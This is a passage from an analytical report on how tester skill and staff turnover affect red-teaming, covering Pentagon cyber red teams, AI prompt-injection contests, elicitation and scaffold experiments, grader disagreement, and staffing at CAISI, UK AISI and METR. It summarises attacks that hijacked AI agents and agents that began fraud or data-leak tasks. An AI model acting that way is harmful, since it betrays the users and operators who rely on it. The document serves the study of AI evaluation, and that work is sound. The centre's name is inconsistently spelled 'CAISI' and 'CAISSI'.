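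The office's pass rates are just as ambiguous. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. The systems may have improved, or the attacks may have become weaker. Chance could also plausibly explain the difference, because if the true rate were still 30%, at least six of 12 systems would pass about 12% of the time. The figures cover physical as well as cyber attacks, so they are a poor measure of red-team skill.

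DOT&E's overall ratings of test adequacy show no sign of decline. In fiscal 2025 it rated testing as adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations for which it judged this, and described the results as comparable to the previous nine years. Cyber red teams do only part of this testing, so their losses might not show up in the total. Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the testers. At an Air Force operations centre, a test team could not collect usable data on new software because of operational constraints, system administration decisions and poor support from the programme's own office.

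DOT&E had some reason to stress the shortages, because it asked for more resources in the same chapters that described them. But it depends on teams that the armed services own, so it was well placed to notice when no team was available. The teams did useful work despite the shortages. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E reported that commands almost always did better in later assessments.

### What the office tried

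In fiscal 2022 DOT&E recommended significantly higher pay, more efficient hiring and more freedom to work from home for key people such as experienced red-teamers. A year later it wrote that the red teams still could not keep pace with private-sector salaries and opportunities, so either nobody had acted on the advice or it had not had time to work.

In fiscal 2018 DOT&E proposed tools to automate some attacks, which would make up for the shortage of red-teamers and allow continuous testing. It started developing partly automated tools the next year. In fiscal 2021 the red teams still lacked the automation they needed, and in fiscal 2023 the office began a new project to find and buy tools for the teams' existing tasks. Most of this work came before AI agents could carry out long cyber tasks, so its slow progress is a poor guide to what automation could do now.

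The office also recruited scarce advanced operators from government red teams, national laboratories, universities, industry and elsewhere, and lent them to teams. In fiscal 2019 it began sending experts to teams whose skills had atrophied, hoping those teams would be ready for missions again in fiscal 2020. It warned that this would work only if the armed services gave the teams much more support. Two years later, red teams still could not routinely imitate an attack by a sophisticated state. By fiscal 2022 the office was also worried about keeping the advanced operators, because private firms also wanted to hire them.

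Longer attacks have the best record. They supported assessments at three commands in fiscal 2017, and by fiscal 2023 three certified red teams were supporting seven. One operation that year lasted about six months and involved three red teams. When an exercise begins, the team already on the network can hand its access to the exercise red team, which then does not have to spend its week or two breaking in. The handover is also a form of skill continuity, because one team can use what another has learned. But an attack lasting months needs more staff, who are already in short supply.

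### How much of this applies to AI testing

AI red teams share the two problems DOT&E complained about most: private firms can outbid public employers for their staff, and a few senior people determine how realistic a test can be. Their testing windows can also be as short as a military exercise. The Pentagon's experience suggests longer access could reveal flaws that a short test misses, but AI evaluators usually need a developer's agreement to get it.

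Losing one person would probably hurt an AI team more than it would one of the Pentagon's cyber red teams. An Army team that takes part in four events a week must have many people who can do similar work, and DOT&E can borrow specialists from elsewhere. A small AI evaluator may have neither colleagues who can take over the work nor outside specialists to borrow.

AI testers also have no equivalent of NSA certification. Certification would help a government or a developer choose a competent team, but in fiscal 2019 several teams that DOT&E could no longer use effectively were still certified. A certificate for AI red teams would need frequent renewal, because their methods go out of date even faster than those of cyber red teams. The field would also have to agree on what a competent team does.

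DOT&E uses the military teams every year and publishes its complaints. AI evaluators work for a changing set of developers and officials, and nobody outside the teams reports each year on whether they have enough skilled people. DOT&E can also compare its red teams with what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers, while AI testers have no such description of everything a new model can do.

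Cyber red-teaming and AI red-teaming are starting to overlap. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E was arranging to obtain AI models for military red teams to practise attacking, and its latest report lists AI among the subjects in which cyber test teams need more expertise. The Pentagon will therefore be looking for some of the same people as the AI companies and government institutes.

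## Experiments on how much the tester's skill changes an AI test result

When a military red team failed to break into a network, the Pentagon's test office could not easily tell whether the network was strong or the team was weak. AI researchers can separate these explanations more easily because hundreds of people can attack copies of the same model. Any difference in their results must then come from the testers, their methods or chance.

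### How far apart competition participants are

Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosts large public red-teaming contests. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 of these attempts, or about one in 29, succeeded across 22 models.

Participants contributed unevenly in a smaller Gray Swan contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by planting text in material the agents were reading. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with two or three for the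 other 414.

This large gap may come from persistence rather than skill. The 50 participants who tried most often made about 4,800 attempts each, while the others made about 80. If those 50 also had the most successes, both groups succeeded in about 3% of their attempts. Skill could still have played a part, because people who are good at something tend to keep going, and the better participants may have chosen harder targets.

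The attacks that worked most widely are better evidence of skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack families that needed only small changes to work in several scenarios and against several models. Four of the five each came from a single participant. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so without one participant the contest might have missed the most widespread weakness it found.

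How far the best testers outperform the median depends on the tasks. In a contest with 217 active players and 11 tasks, described in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025), more than half the players solved at least ten tasks and a third solved all 11, so the median player was at most one task behind the best. By contrast, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, report that 41% of the 1,674 users of Crucible, a practice site that the security company Dreadnode runs, never solved a challenge. But the median user made only 18 attempts, while the busiest made 37,698, so many of those who solved nothing probably gave up early.

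None of these events gave recruited experts and a random sample of the public the same task and the same amount of time, so they provide little evidence of how much better a professional red team would do than a crowd. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that the average participant is a misleading measure of human ability because open contests attract many beginners as well as specialists. Gray Swan repeated its contest several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If Gray Swan published returning participants' results, researchers could check whether the same people do well each time, which would be stronger evidence of skill than the totals from one contest.

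### How much better elicitation raises a score

Elicitation experiments measure the tester's contribution more cleanly, because researchers can run one model through several set-ups. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives an example from InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking tasks on which GPT-4o had scored up to 40%. Petrov, Volkov and two colleagues at Palisade Research raised the same model's score to 92% in five weeks. An evaluator who had stopped at 40% would have missed more than half of the tasks it could solve. Petrov and Volkov chose this case to show that evaluators underestimate models, so the gain is probably near the high end of what better elicitation achieves.

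Palisade invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions in March 2025. In the first, which had 20 tasks, four of the seven agents solved 19, one solved 18 and two solved 14. One team had spent about 500 hours building its agent and a solo entrant had spent 17, yet both solved 19. A week later, four agents attempted a harder set of 62 tasks. The 500-hour agent solved 20, and Palisade's own three entries solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of these tasks required interacting with outside machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. Extra engineering therefore made little difference on the easy set but may have mattered a great deal on the hard one. However, the organisers were comparing whole agents, so some of the gap may have come from the underlying models.

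In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran the same five recent models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions that required web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Part of the gap may be due to tools, because the simplest scaffold gave the model a web browser, while the other two gave it a search tool and a text editor.

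Hacking tasks show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the two best agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved half of the medium-difficulty tasks. A third agent solved only one of these tasks whichever model it used, and a fourth solved none.

The evidence is more mixed for tests of whether a model behaves safely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six leading models in four set-ups. By Starace's summary, the set-up had a small effect when the test format stayed the same. The same paper cites other research, on 750 tasks, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model. Skill at elicitation may matter more for measuring what a model can do than what it tends to do, but these results don't settle the question.

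Testers also have to decide when to stop trying to improve a model's score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that there is no clear stopping point, because someone can always find another way to improve it. It says that asking testers to put in more effort than an attacker would is probably too cautious. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI faced this decision with two open-weight models and turned down a recommendation to use better scaffolds in all its measurements, because it had tried them in some and expected little further gain. OpenAI may well have been right, but this kind of judgement requires experience of elicitation, which a team can lose when people leave.

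The effort testers put in can also vary from one model to the next. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its Time Horizon paper and less on the others. Such differences could widen if a staff member left midway through a series of tests.

### Human and automated testers

Automation appears to have a clear advantage in the Crucible data. Mulla and colleagues compared cases where users worked on a challenge by hand with cases where they ran a program at least part of the time. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the automated cases and 47.6% of the manual ones. The rate was 76.9% for users who relied entirely on automation and 63.1% for those who mixed the two. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, users who succeeded by hand were faster than those who succeeded with automation.

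This comparison cannot show that a given tester would do 22 points better with a program. Users chose their own methods, and someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about security than the typical visitor. Only about 5% of the cases involved automation. The classification also favoured automation, because Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. People who gave up after a few tries therefore counted against the manual method. One of the two AI models that helped classify the sessions labelled 580 as automated, and the other labelled 881.

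*The Attacker Moves Second* adds that the cost of an attempt differs greatly between people and programs. A program may make thousands of attempts for each one a person makes, so its success rate per attempt can look low even if it finds more flaws in an afternoon. The comparison would be fairer if an evaluator gave both the same budget or number of hours and counted the distinct flaws each one finds.

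Someone also has to tell an automated attacker what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much those instructions matter. The researchers adapted instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI, into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same attacking model, which generated 100 attacks per version to use against five target models. No human testers took part, and an AI model graded the 20,812 usable results.

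Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often with formal definitions of harm (15.1%) than without them (18.7%). Both comparisons use only five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways.

Feffer and colleagues assigned the type of harm themselves, so its effect is easier to interpret. A typical change in the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). However, the properties of the instructions that they measured, such as length and examples, explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack worked. Rewriting instructions takes little effort and seems worthwhile, but it won't make a weak attacker strong.

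### Whether graders and institutes agree

Two teams can run the same test and report different results if they grade it differently. An international network of government AI institutes has studied this in joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and found no later one. The United States did not take part in the third.

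*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which involved eight countries and the European Commission. Half of it tested whether two AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The institutes gave each agent 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and people and two other AI models graded the agents' behavior. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely, and the other disagreed in 23% to 41%.

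The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. In some cases an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI graders passed it. A team that replaced a departing transcript reader with an AI grader would therefore probably report safer models even if the models had not changed.

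Human graders also disagreed with one another at times. Some saw harm where others saw none, and some were more willing to mark a case as impossible to judge. A 15% disagreement with an AI grader would be less worrying if two people disagreed just as often. The institutes recommend settling the ambiguous tasks before grading starts, which would also make it easier for a new grader to take over.

In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, AI systems judged attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts at the government institutes. Appeals should correct many cases where the AI grader wrongly rejected a successful attack. They are less likely to correct cases where it accepted a failed attack, because participants have no reason to appeal a decision in their favour.

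In the cybersecurity half of the joint exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions and removing a tool had no significant effect. Making the output more random made one model perform worse, and the choice of task set had the largest effect. This is the best evidence that small choices by the tester don't always change the result.

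The three institutes made only modest changes, though. They added some advice about reasoning to the instructions and removed tools that largely duplicated one another. One of the two task sets was InterCode, on which Palisade's five weeks of work had more than doubled GPT-4o's score. The institutes also started from a shared set-up, so they could not find out whether they would have reached the same answer working separately.

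Chance makes differences between testers hard to see. Over ten attempts at each InterCode task, one model both succeeded and failed on 49% of the tasks, and the second model did so on 57%. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A manager who compares two testers on one attempt each would learn very little about either.

### An example with ten testers

Suppose a model has one serious flaw and ten skilled testers look for it. Each has a 10% chance of finding it in the time available. If their chances are independent, all ten miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the team finds it 65% of the time. If three of them leave and are replaced by novices who each have a 2% chance, the team's chance falls to 1 − (0.9⁷ × 0.98³), or 55%. A team of ten novices would find the flaw 18% of the time.

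A report that finds no flaw should reassure readers less when the testers are less skilled. Suppose a reader initially gives a particular flaw a 50% chance of existing, and the testers never report a flaw that isn't there. If the testers would miss the flaw with probability *m* when it exists, the chance that it exists after they report finding nothing is *m* / (1 + *m*).

| Team | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance that the flaw exists after a clean report |
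|---|---|---|
| Ten skilled testers | 65% | 26% |
| Seven skilled testers and three novices | 55% | 31% |
| Seven skilled testers and three empty posts | 52% | 32% |
| Ten novices | 18% | 45% |

The 10% and 2% are assumptions, and the real gap could be larger or smaller. With these figures, filling the three posts with novices is only slightly better than leaving them empty, even though the team would look fully staffed. More time could make up for less skill, since a novice with five independent tries would have almost a 10% chance, but a short testing window may not allow five tries.

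Assuming independence also overstates how often the team finds a flaw, because people who learned from the same course or colleague tend to look in the same places. Suppose the skilled testers' shared training covers half of all possible flaws, and each tester has a 20% chance of finding a flaw it covers and no chance of finding any other. Each tester's overall chance of finding the flaw is still 10%, but the team of ten now finds it only 45% of the time, and the chance that a flaw exists despite a clean report rises from 26% to 36%.

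Shared training would also reduce the effect of departures. If three of these testers left and the team hired novices who did not share their blind spots, its chance of finding the flaw would fall by less than two percentage points, to 43%, because the testers who left knew little that their colleagues did not. A team whose members all know different things finds more flaws, but loses more of its ability to find them when a member leaves.

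### Whether automation makes individual skill less important

The tester's skill may matter less as software becomes able to do what a gifted tester used to do. Once someone has found an attack, anyone can reuse it. The organisers of the 2025 contest collected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Within ten tries per scenario, most models had broken their rules in nearly every scenario. A beginner with that collection could expose many flaws that took specialists a month to find. Free software has also made tests easier to run, and teams can use it to keep knowledge when people leave. Starace, an independent researcher, completed 5,907 test runs using UK AISI's framework.

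Old attacks work much less well against the models that are hardest to break. Dziemian and colleagues replayed their contest's successful attacks against every model. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others. A collection of old attacks is therefore a good substitute for skill in testing weaker models, but a team still needs people who can find new attacks on the strongest ones.

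Starace's experiment also shows that someone needs to monitor shared software. A software defect spoiled some of the runs, mostly those with the better scaffolds. Counting these runs as wrong answers halved the measured gap between scaffolds for Opus on the harder questions, from 28 points to 14.

Stronger AI attackers may not remove the need for good instructions either. When Feffer and colleagues repeated their experiment with a leading commercial model as the attacker, more attacks succeeded, but the main effects of the instructions remained. But the Crucible data end in March 2025, before AI agents could work on long tasks as well as they do now, so automation probably has a larger advantage today than those figures suggest, at least for searching through known kinds of weakness.

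On balance, the results suggest that skill matters, especially for difficult tasks, resistant models and deciding what to look for. It matters less when a team repeats a standard test with agreed tools and several attempts at each task. But none of these experiments followed a team before and after someone left. A team keeps the departing person's code and notes, and colleagues may cover much of the work, so the loss could be smaller than the gap between a skilled tester and a novice. It could be larger if the person who left was the only one who would have noticed a defect like the one in Starace's runs.

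## Personnel records of government AI testing institutes

Government institutes come closer than the experiments to showing what happens to a team over time. Over about two years, the American centre, CAISI, lost directors and staff while the British one, UK AISI, grew several times over, and companies gave both models to test. But most of the public record concerns directors, budgets and parent agencies, and very little of it covers how many testers the institutes had.

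### Staff cuts at the American centre's parent agency

In February 2025, recent hires at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, expected to lose their jobs. Axios reported that month that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme. Axios described the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, as "gutted", but gave no number for it. The fear was reasonable because federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, and an institute founded in 2023 would have had few people who had finished theirs. The institute's leader had also left earlier that month.

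NIST eventually lost more people than that, but through resignations and other voluntary schemes. In early 2026 Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since January 2025. His laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If the laboratory hired nobody in that time, it lost nearly a quarter of its staff.

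The large number who chose to leave matters because voluntary departures were the harmful kind in the Belgian audit study. When an employer invites everyone to resign, those who accept are likely to include many who can easily find work elsewhere, such as AI specialists.

Neither of Stine's figures measures how many AI testers left. CAISI reports directly to NIST's director and is not part of Stine's laboratory, so it could have lost a larger share of its staff than the laboratory did. It could also have lost a smaller share, because Stine said that NIST would put critical technologies and the administration's priorities first.

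One of the laboratory's programmes checks the encryption in products that the government buys, which used to mean reading hundreds of pages of documents for each one. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. He did not attribute the improvement to the smaller staff, and thought the backlog would be much shorter if the programme had kept the people it recently lost. A falling backlog can therefore hide the harm done by departures. However, encryption checks follow a fixed standard, which makes them easier to automate than most tests of a new AI model.

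### How many people the centre can afford

The Associated Press called CAISSI "tiny" in November 2026 without giving a headcount, but CAISSI's budget allows a rough estimate. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. It also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, so IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million.

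IFP also estimated that a member of technical staff costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including salary, benefits and other expenses. Its allowances for overheads, contractors and computing bring the total to roughly $454,000 per person. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 33 people and $10 million for about 22.

An estimate based on the government's own plans is nearly the same. NIST asked for $16.05 million in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* to add 34 posts to its work on AI, or about $472,000 per post. IFP describes a $16 million expansion of CAISSI in the same request, so most or all of these posts seem to be meant for the centre. At that rate, CAISSI's recent funding would cover 21 to 32 posts.

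These are estimates of how many staff the centre can pay for. The actual number of people working there could differ because other agencies can lend it staff and it has also worked with guest researchers. If its six teams have about 30 people in total, each team has about five. One resignation would remove a fifth of a team, such as the one that tests models for cyber risks or the one that tests for chemical and biological risks.

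The budget submission can also be used to check for vacancies. For 2026, NIST planned 93 AI posts across the agency but only 82 full-time equivalents, a measure of the work its staff would do. The gap is 12%, against about 7% for NIST as a whole, but it falls to about 8% if posts that NIST expected to fund for only part of the year are counted as a full year's work. On paper, the AI programmes were therefore hardly shorter of staff than the agency as a whole. However, these figures are advance plans, not counts of people in post, and CAISI accounts for only some of the 93 posts.

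CAISI appears more understaffed when judged by its workload than by its vacancies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, including national-security tests and analysis of foreign competitors. IFP estimated that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year and that one able to do all the plan's AI readiness work would need $84 million. In 2026, CAISI had less than a fifth of the larger amount.

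IFP based its estimate partly on conversations with evaluation organisations, which might gain from a larger market for their work. But one of its assumptions probably makes the estimate too low. IFP expects a set of tests to run for many years before needing major updates, so the staff who built it can move to other work. If the tests become outdated as quickly as METR's Time Horizon, CAISSI would need to keep its test builders permanently.

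The White House has acknowledged a shortage. Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that it was hard to recruit testers to government when private employers would pay them more. A bill before Congress would give the centre $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes it needs closer to $100 million. In November, a month into the fiscal year for which NIST had requested the 34 posts, the Associated Press was still reporting a budget of $10 million.

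### Four leaders and a halt to publication

CAISI has had several leaders since the first one left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him four days later. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. According to Axios' *Scoop* on his resignation, Commerce Department officials said they had always meant the appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, which has about 2,700 posts, became CAISI's acting director and still held both jobs in November.

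These changes do not seem to have stopped the testing. NIST published findings from CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, carried out in the same month that the centre's leadership passed from Burns to Fall. Transformer's two sources said in July that the centre was still testing the most advanced models. It also still had well-known technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

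CAISSI stopped publishing its assessments of models, and reporting from June 2026 largely explains why. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre was still evaluating models internally. Fall was director at the time, so a vacancy in that post cannot have been the reason, and a team that had lost too many testers would not have needed an instruction to stop.

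The instruction explains why publication stopped in June but may not fully explain why it had not resumed by November, since the officials presented the halt as a pause. A centre with an acting director and fewer staff might be slow to resume publishing even after the White House allowed it.

The White House's role has grown since then. On 12 October CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre. Three people would be about a tenth of a staff of 30. The centre might lose little of their knowledge if they kept directing its tests. If they advised on policy instead, the effect on the testers would be much like three resignations, except that colleagues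 could still call them with questions.

According to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, critics of the centre's informal reporting to the White House feared that the administration could alter or mute its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money. The story does not say which teams the departing CAISI staff worked on. This matters because losing two of five cyber testers could seriously damage a cyber evaluation, whereas losing two administrators would have little effect on it.

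CAISSI is not replacing them through open recruitment. Its careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists all six of its teams as not hiring. In December 2025, when the centre still called itself CAISI, it invited people to express interest in working there, including as federal employees.

The notice does not give a reason. Money is a plausible one, because the period covered by the loan ended with the fiscal year on 30 September. If funding fell from $15 million to $10 million, the centre could pay for about 11 fewer people at IFP's prices. The centre may also be waiting for a permanent director, or for the White House to decide what the centre should do. Every post could even be full, although that would be surprising after departures large enough for the press to report. One narrow route remains open through the Applied Systems team, which still takes part in a research associateship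 programme with application rounds in February and August.

### Growth at the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, has grown. In February 2024 it reported that it had hired 23 researchers, and by mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not give the number of years. This would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

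Rapid growth also leaves a team with many people who are new to its work. Even if none of the 23 researchers had left, they would make up less than a quarter of a technical staff of 100 about 28 months later. If a quarter of them had left each year, about 12 would remain. The counts of 23 and 100 may not cover the same jobs, so the true share could be somewhat higher, but most of the institute's testers must have joined since early 2024. Many will have brought experience from AI companies and universities, but they would still have needed time to learn the institute's own tests.

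Headcount alone is a poor measure of skill continuity. Suppose two institutes each grow from 80 people to 100, one by hiring 20 and losing nobody, the other by hiring 45 and losing 25. Both would report the same growth, but the second would have lost nearly a third of its original staff. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need the number of leavers and their length of service, and the institute's public profile includes neither.

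The government plans to spend another £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab could give UK AISI a partner with rare expertise, but it could also compete with UK AISI for the few people who understand both biology and AI.

UK AISI has also had an interim director. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took the post in September 2025 and was still interim director in mid-2026. The institute kept publishing throughout, perhaps partly because other senior staff have stronger positions. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives the institute influence but means that her departure would leave both posts vacant.

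| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10m in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, plus a $10m loan spread over 2025 and 2026 | £66m in mid-2026, with £120m more promised in October 2026 |
| Staff | About 20 to 35 people, estimated from its budget | More than 100 technical staff in mid-2026 |
| Departures | Reported in November 2026 without a number | Not given in the institute's public profile |
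| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Interim director since September 2025 |
| Hiring | All six teams closed on 30 September 2026 | Advertised for red-teamers in 2026 |
| Publication | Halted in June 2026 | Described a cyber exercise in August 2026 |

### Why the budget comparisons differ

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, Transformer puts it at just over one-sixth, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts it at roughly one-tenth.

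Most of the disagreement comes from the loan. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million. That is 5.7 times CAISSI's $15 million with the loan, which matches Transformer's figure, and 8.6 times the $10 million without it, which is close to the Associated Press's. The federation's one-tenth may be a rounder version of the same comparison. The loan period is over, so the figure without the loan is now the better guide.

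Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including "up to" $10 million for the centre. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, so NIST could also support the centre with other money.

Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding, so it had up to 1.9 times as much money per person. Some of that money may go to computing and to outside research, for which UK AISI is providing more than £15 million in grants. The staff ratio is probably a better guide than the budget ratio to how much testing each institute can do, although testers with more computing power can make more attempts at each task.

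### Whether staffing explains the missing credits

Transformer also compared the two institutes' findings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none from CAISSI. Transformer took this as a sign that the British institute was better at the work. The comparison alone does not show that a staff shortage at CAISSI caused the difference.

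A smaller team should find fewer flaws, but it should usually find some. If each institute finds flaws at random, at a rate proportional to its staff, and UK AISI averages three per model, a centre one-third its size would average one. That centre would have about a 14% chance of finding none in two models. If UK AISI averages six, the chance falls to about 2%. Staffing alone could therefore produce two blank entries, though this is unlikely.

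The calculation understates how much staffing could explain, because it assumes a small team does a third of every kind of work. A small team may have nobody who can break a particular kind of safeguard, and it would then find no flaws of that kind however long it worked. A few departures from the team with that skill could have the same effect. The calculation also doesn't account for any difference in how much time the two institutes spent on each model.

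Limits on what CAISSI could make public explain the facts at least as well. Anthropic published its card in June 2026, the same month officials told the centre to stop issuing reports. That instruction covered CAISSI's own assessments, and it is unclear whether a company could still describe what the centre had told it. Even if it could, a company might have hesitated while the White House was deciding how to handle such findings. In May the administration had taken down an announcement that CAISSI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

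CAISSI's findings may also have gone to different readers than UK AISI's. One of CAISSI's teams writes briefings and memos for officials, and its staff work closely with national-security agencies. A vulnerability with security implications might go into a memo that companies aren't allowed to quote. UK AISI also works with security agencies, but it regularly tells developers about the weaknesses it finds.

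Limited access is a weaker explanation, but it can't be ruled out. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since the Biden administration, and OpenAI was lobbying for it to have more resources. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked it. Testers would have little chance of finding anything new if they received a model late or with its misuse filters still on. The lists of credits in the two system cards don't show how long each institute had access.

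NIST has also announced a joint exercise with UK AISI, and the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing. If they divided the tasks for a model and the British testers examined its safeguards, the British institute would get the credits, but this would reveal little about the American testers' skill.

System cards from before June 2026 would be a fairer comparison, because CAISSI was already small then but could still publish. If those cards regularly credit it with finding vulnerabilities, the halt is the likelier reason it is missing from the later ones. If they credit only UK AISI, like the later ones, staffing and the division of labour become more plausible explanations. On the present evidence, CAISSI's small size probably reduced how much it found, but political control over its work better explains why the public saw none of it. More testers would help CAISSI find more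 but would not get its findings published.

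## Hiring and departures at AI companies and independent evaluators

CAISSI has had too little money to employ many testers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise money but could not find enough researchers to hire. METR had about 35 employees at the time, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* An article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reports that Barnes also said in the interview that she wanted a team many times larger and that there was far more work than METR could cover.

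### Whether METR lacks people or sets a high bar

METR is growing, but more slowly than Barnes wants. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026, so it gained about five people by August. At that pace, METR would need more than nine years to reach five times its August size. Both headcounts are round numbers and don't show how many people left in between, so METR may have hired more than five people.

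METR seems to have enough money to hire. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. IFP put the full cost of a technical employee at CAISSI at about $454,000 a year. At that rate, 35 people would cost about $16 million a year, and $71 million would pay for them for four and a half years. METR pays more than the government, but even at twice the cost per person, the money would last more than two years. Donors may have spread their commitments over several years or tied them to particular projects, which would leave METR less freedom to hire.

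Barnes has also described money as more of a constraint on hiring than the interview suggests. In an appeal for donations on a web forum (*elizabethbarnes s quick takes*), she called hiring METR's central constraint but added that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. METR wants to hire people whom those companies also want, so it may have enough money for more positions and still struggle to match the offers its preferred candidates receive.

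METR also chooses its staff carefully. According to its *Careers* page, candidates usually go through some or all of a code screen, take-home tests, technical assessments, behavioural interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. To run evaluations, METR wants strong software engineers who work fast, notice small errors and can come to its Berkeley office three to five days a week. Many engineers have one or two of these qualities, but far fewer have all of them and live near Berkeley or would move there, even with the visa sponsorship METR can probably offer.

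A long selection process also turns away people who could do the job. Suppose a capable candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of five steps, independently. The chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the employer would reject about 41% of capable candidates. With three steps it would reject only 27%, but more of the people it hired would be unsuitable. A bad hire sets a small team back, so METR may be right to be strict even if it leaves posts empty.

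Two facts suggest that strict hiring standards don't fully explain the shortage. METR has hired people with no full-time experience in technical safety work, including one straight from an undergraduate degree. It has also offered a $21,000 bonus to anyone who refers a successful candidate, according to a job-board copy of its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* notice. An employer with plenty of suitable applicants would have little reason to pay that. A count of the people METR rejects and a record of how well they do elsewhere would be stronger evidence, but employers rarely publish such data.

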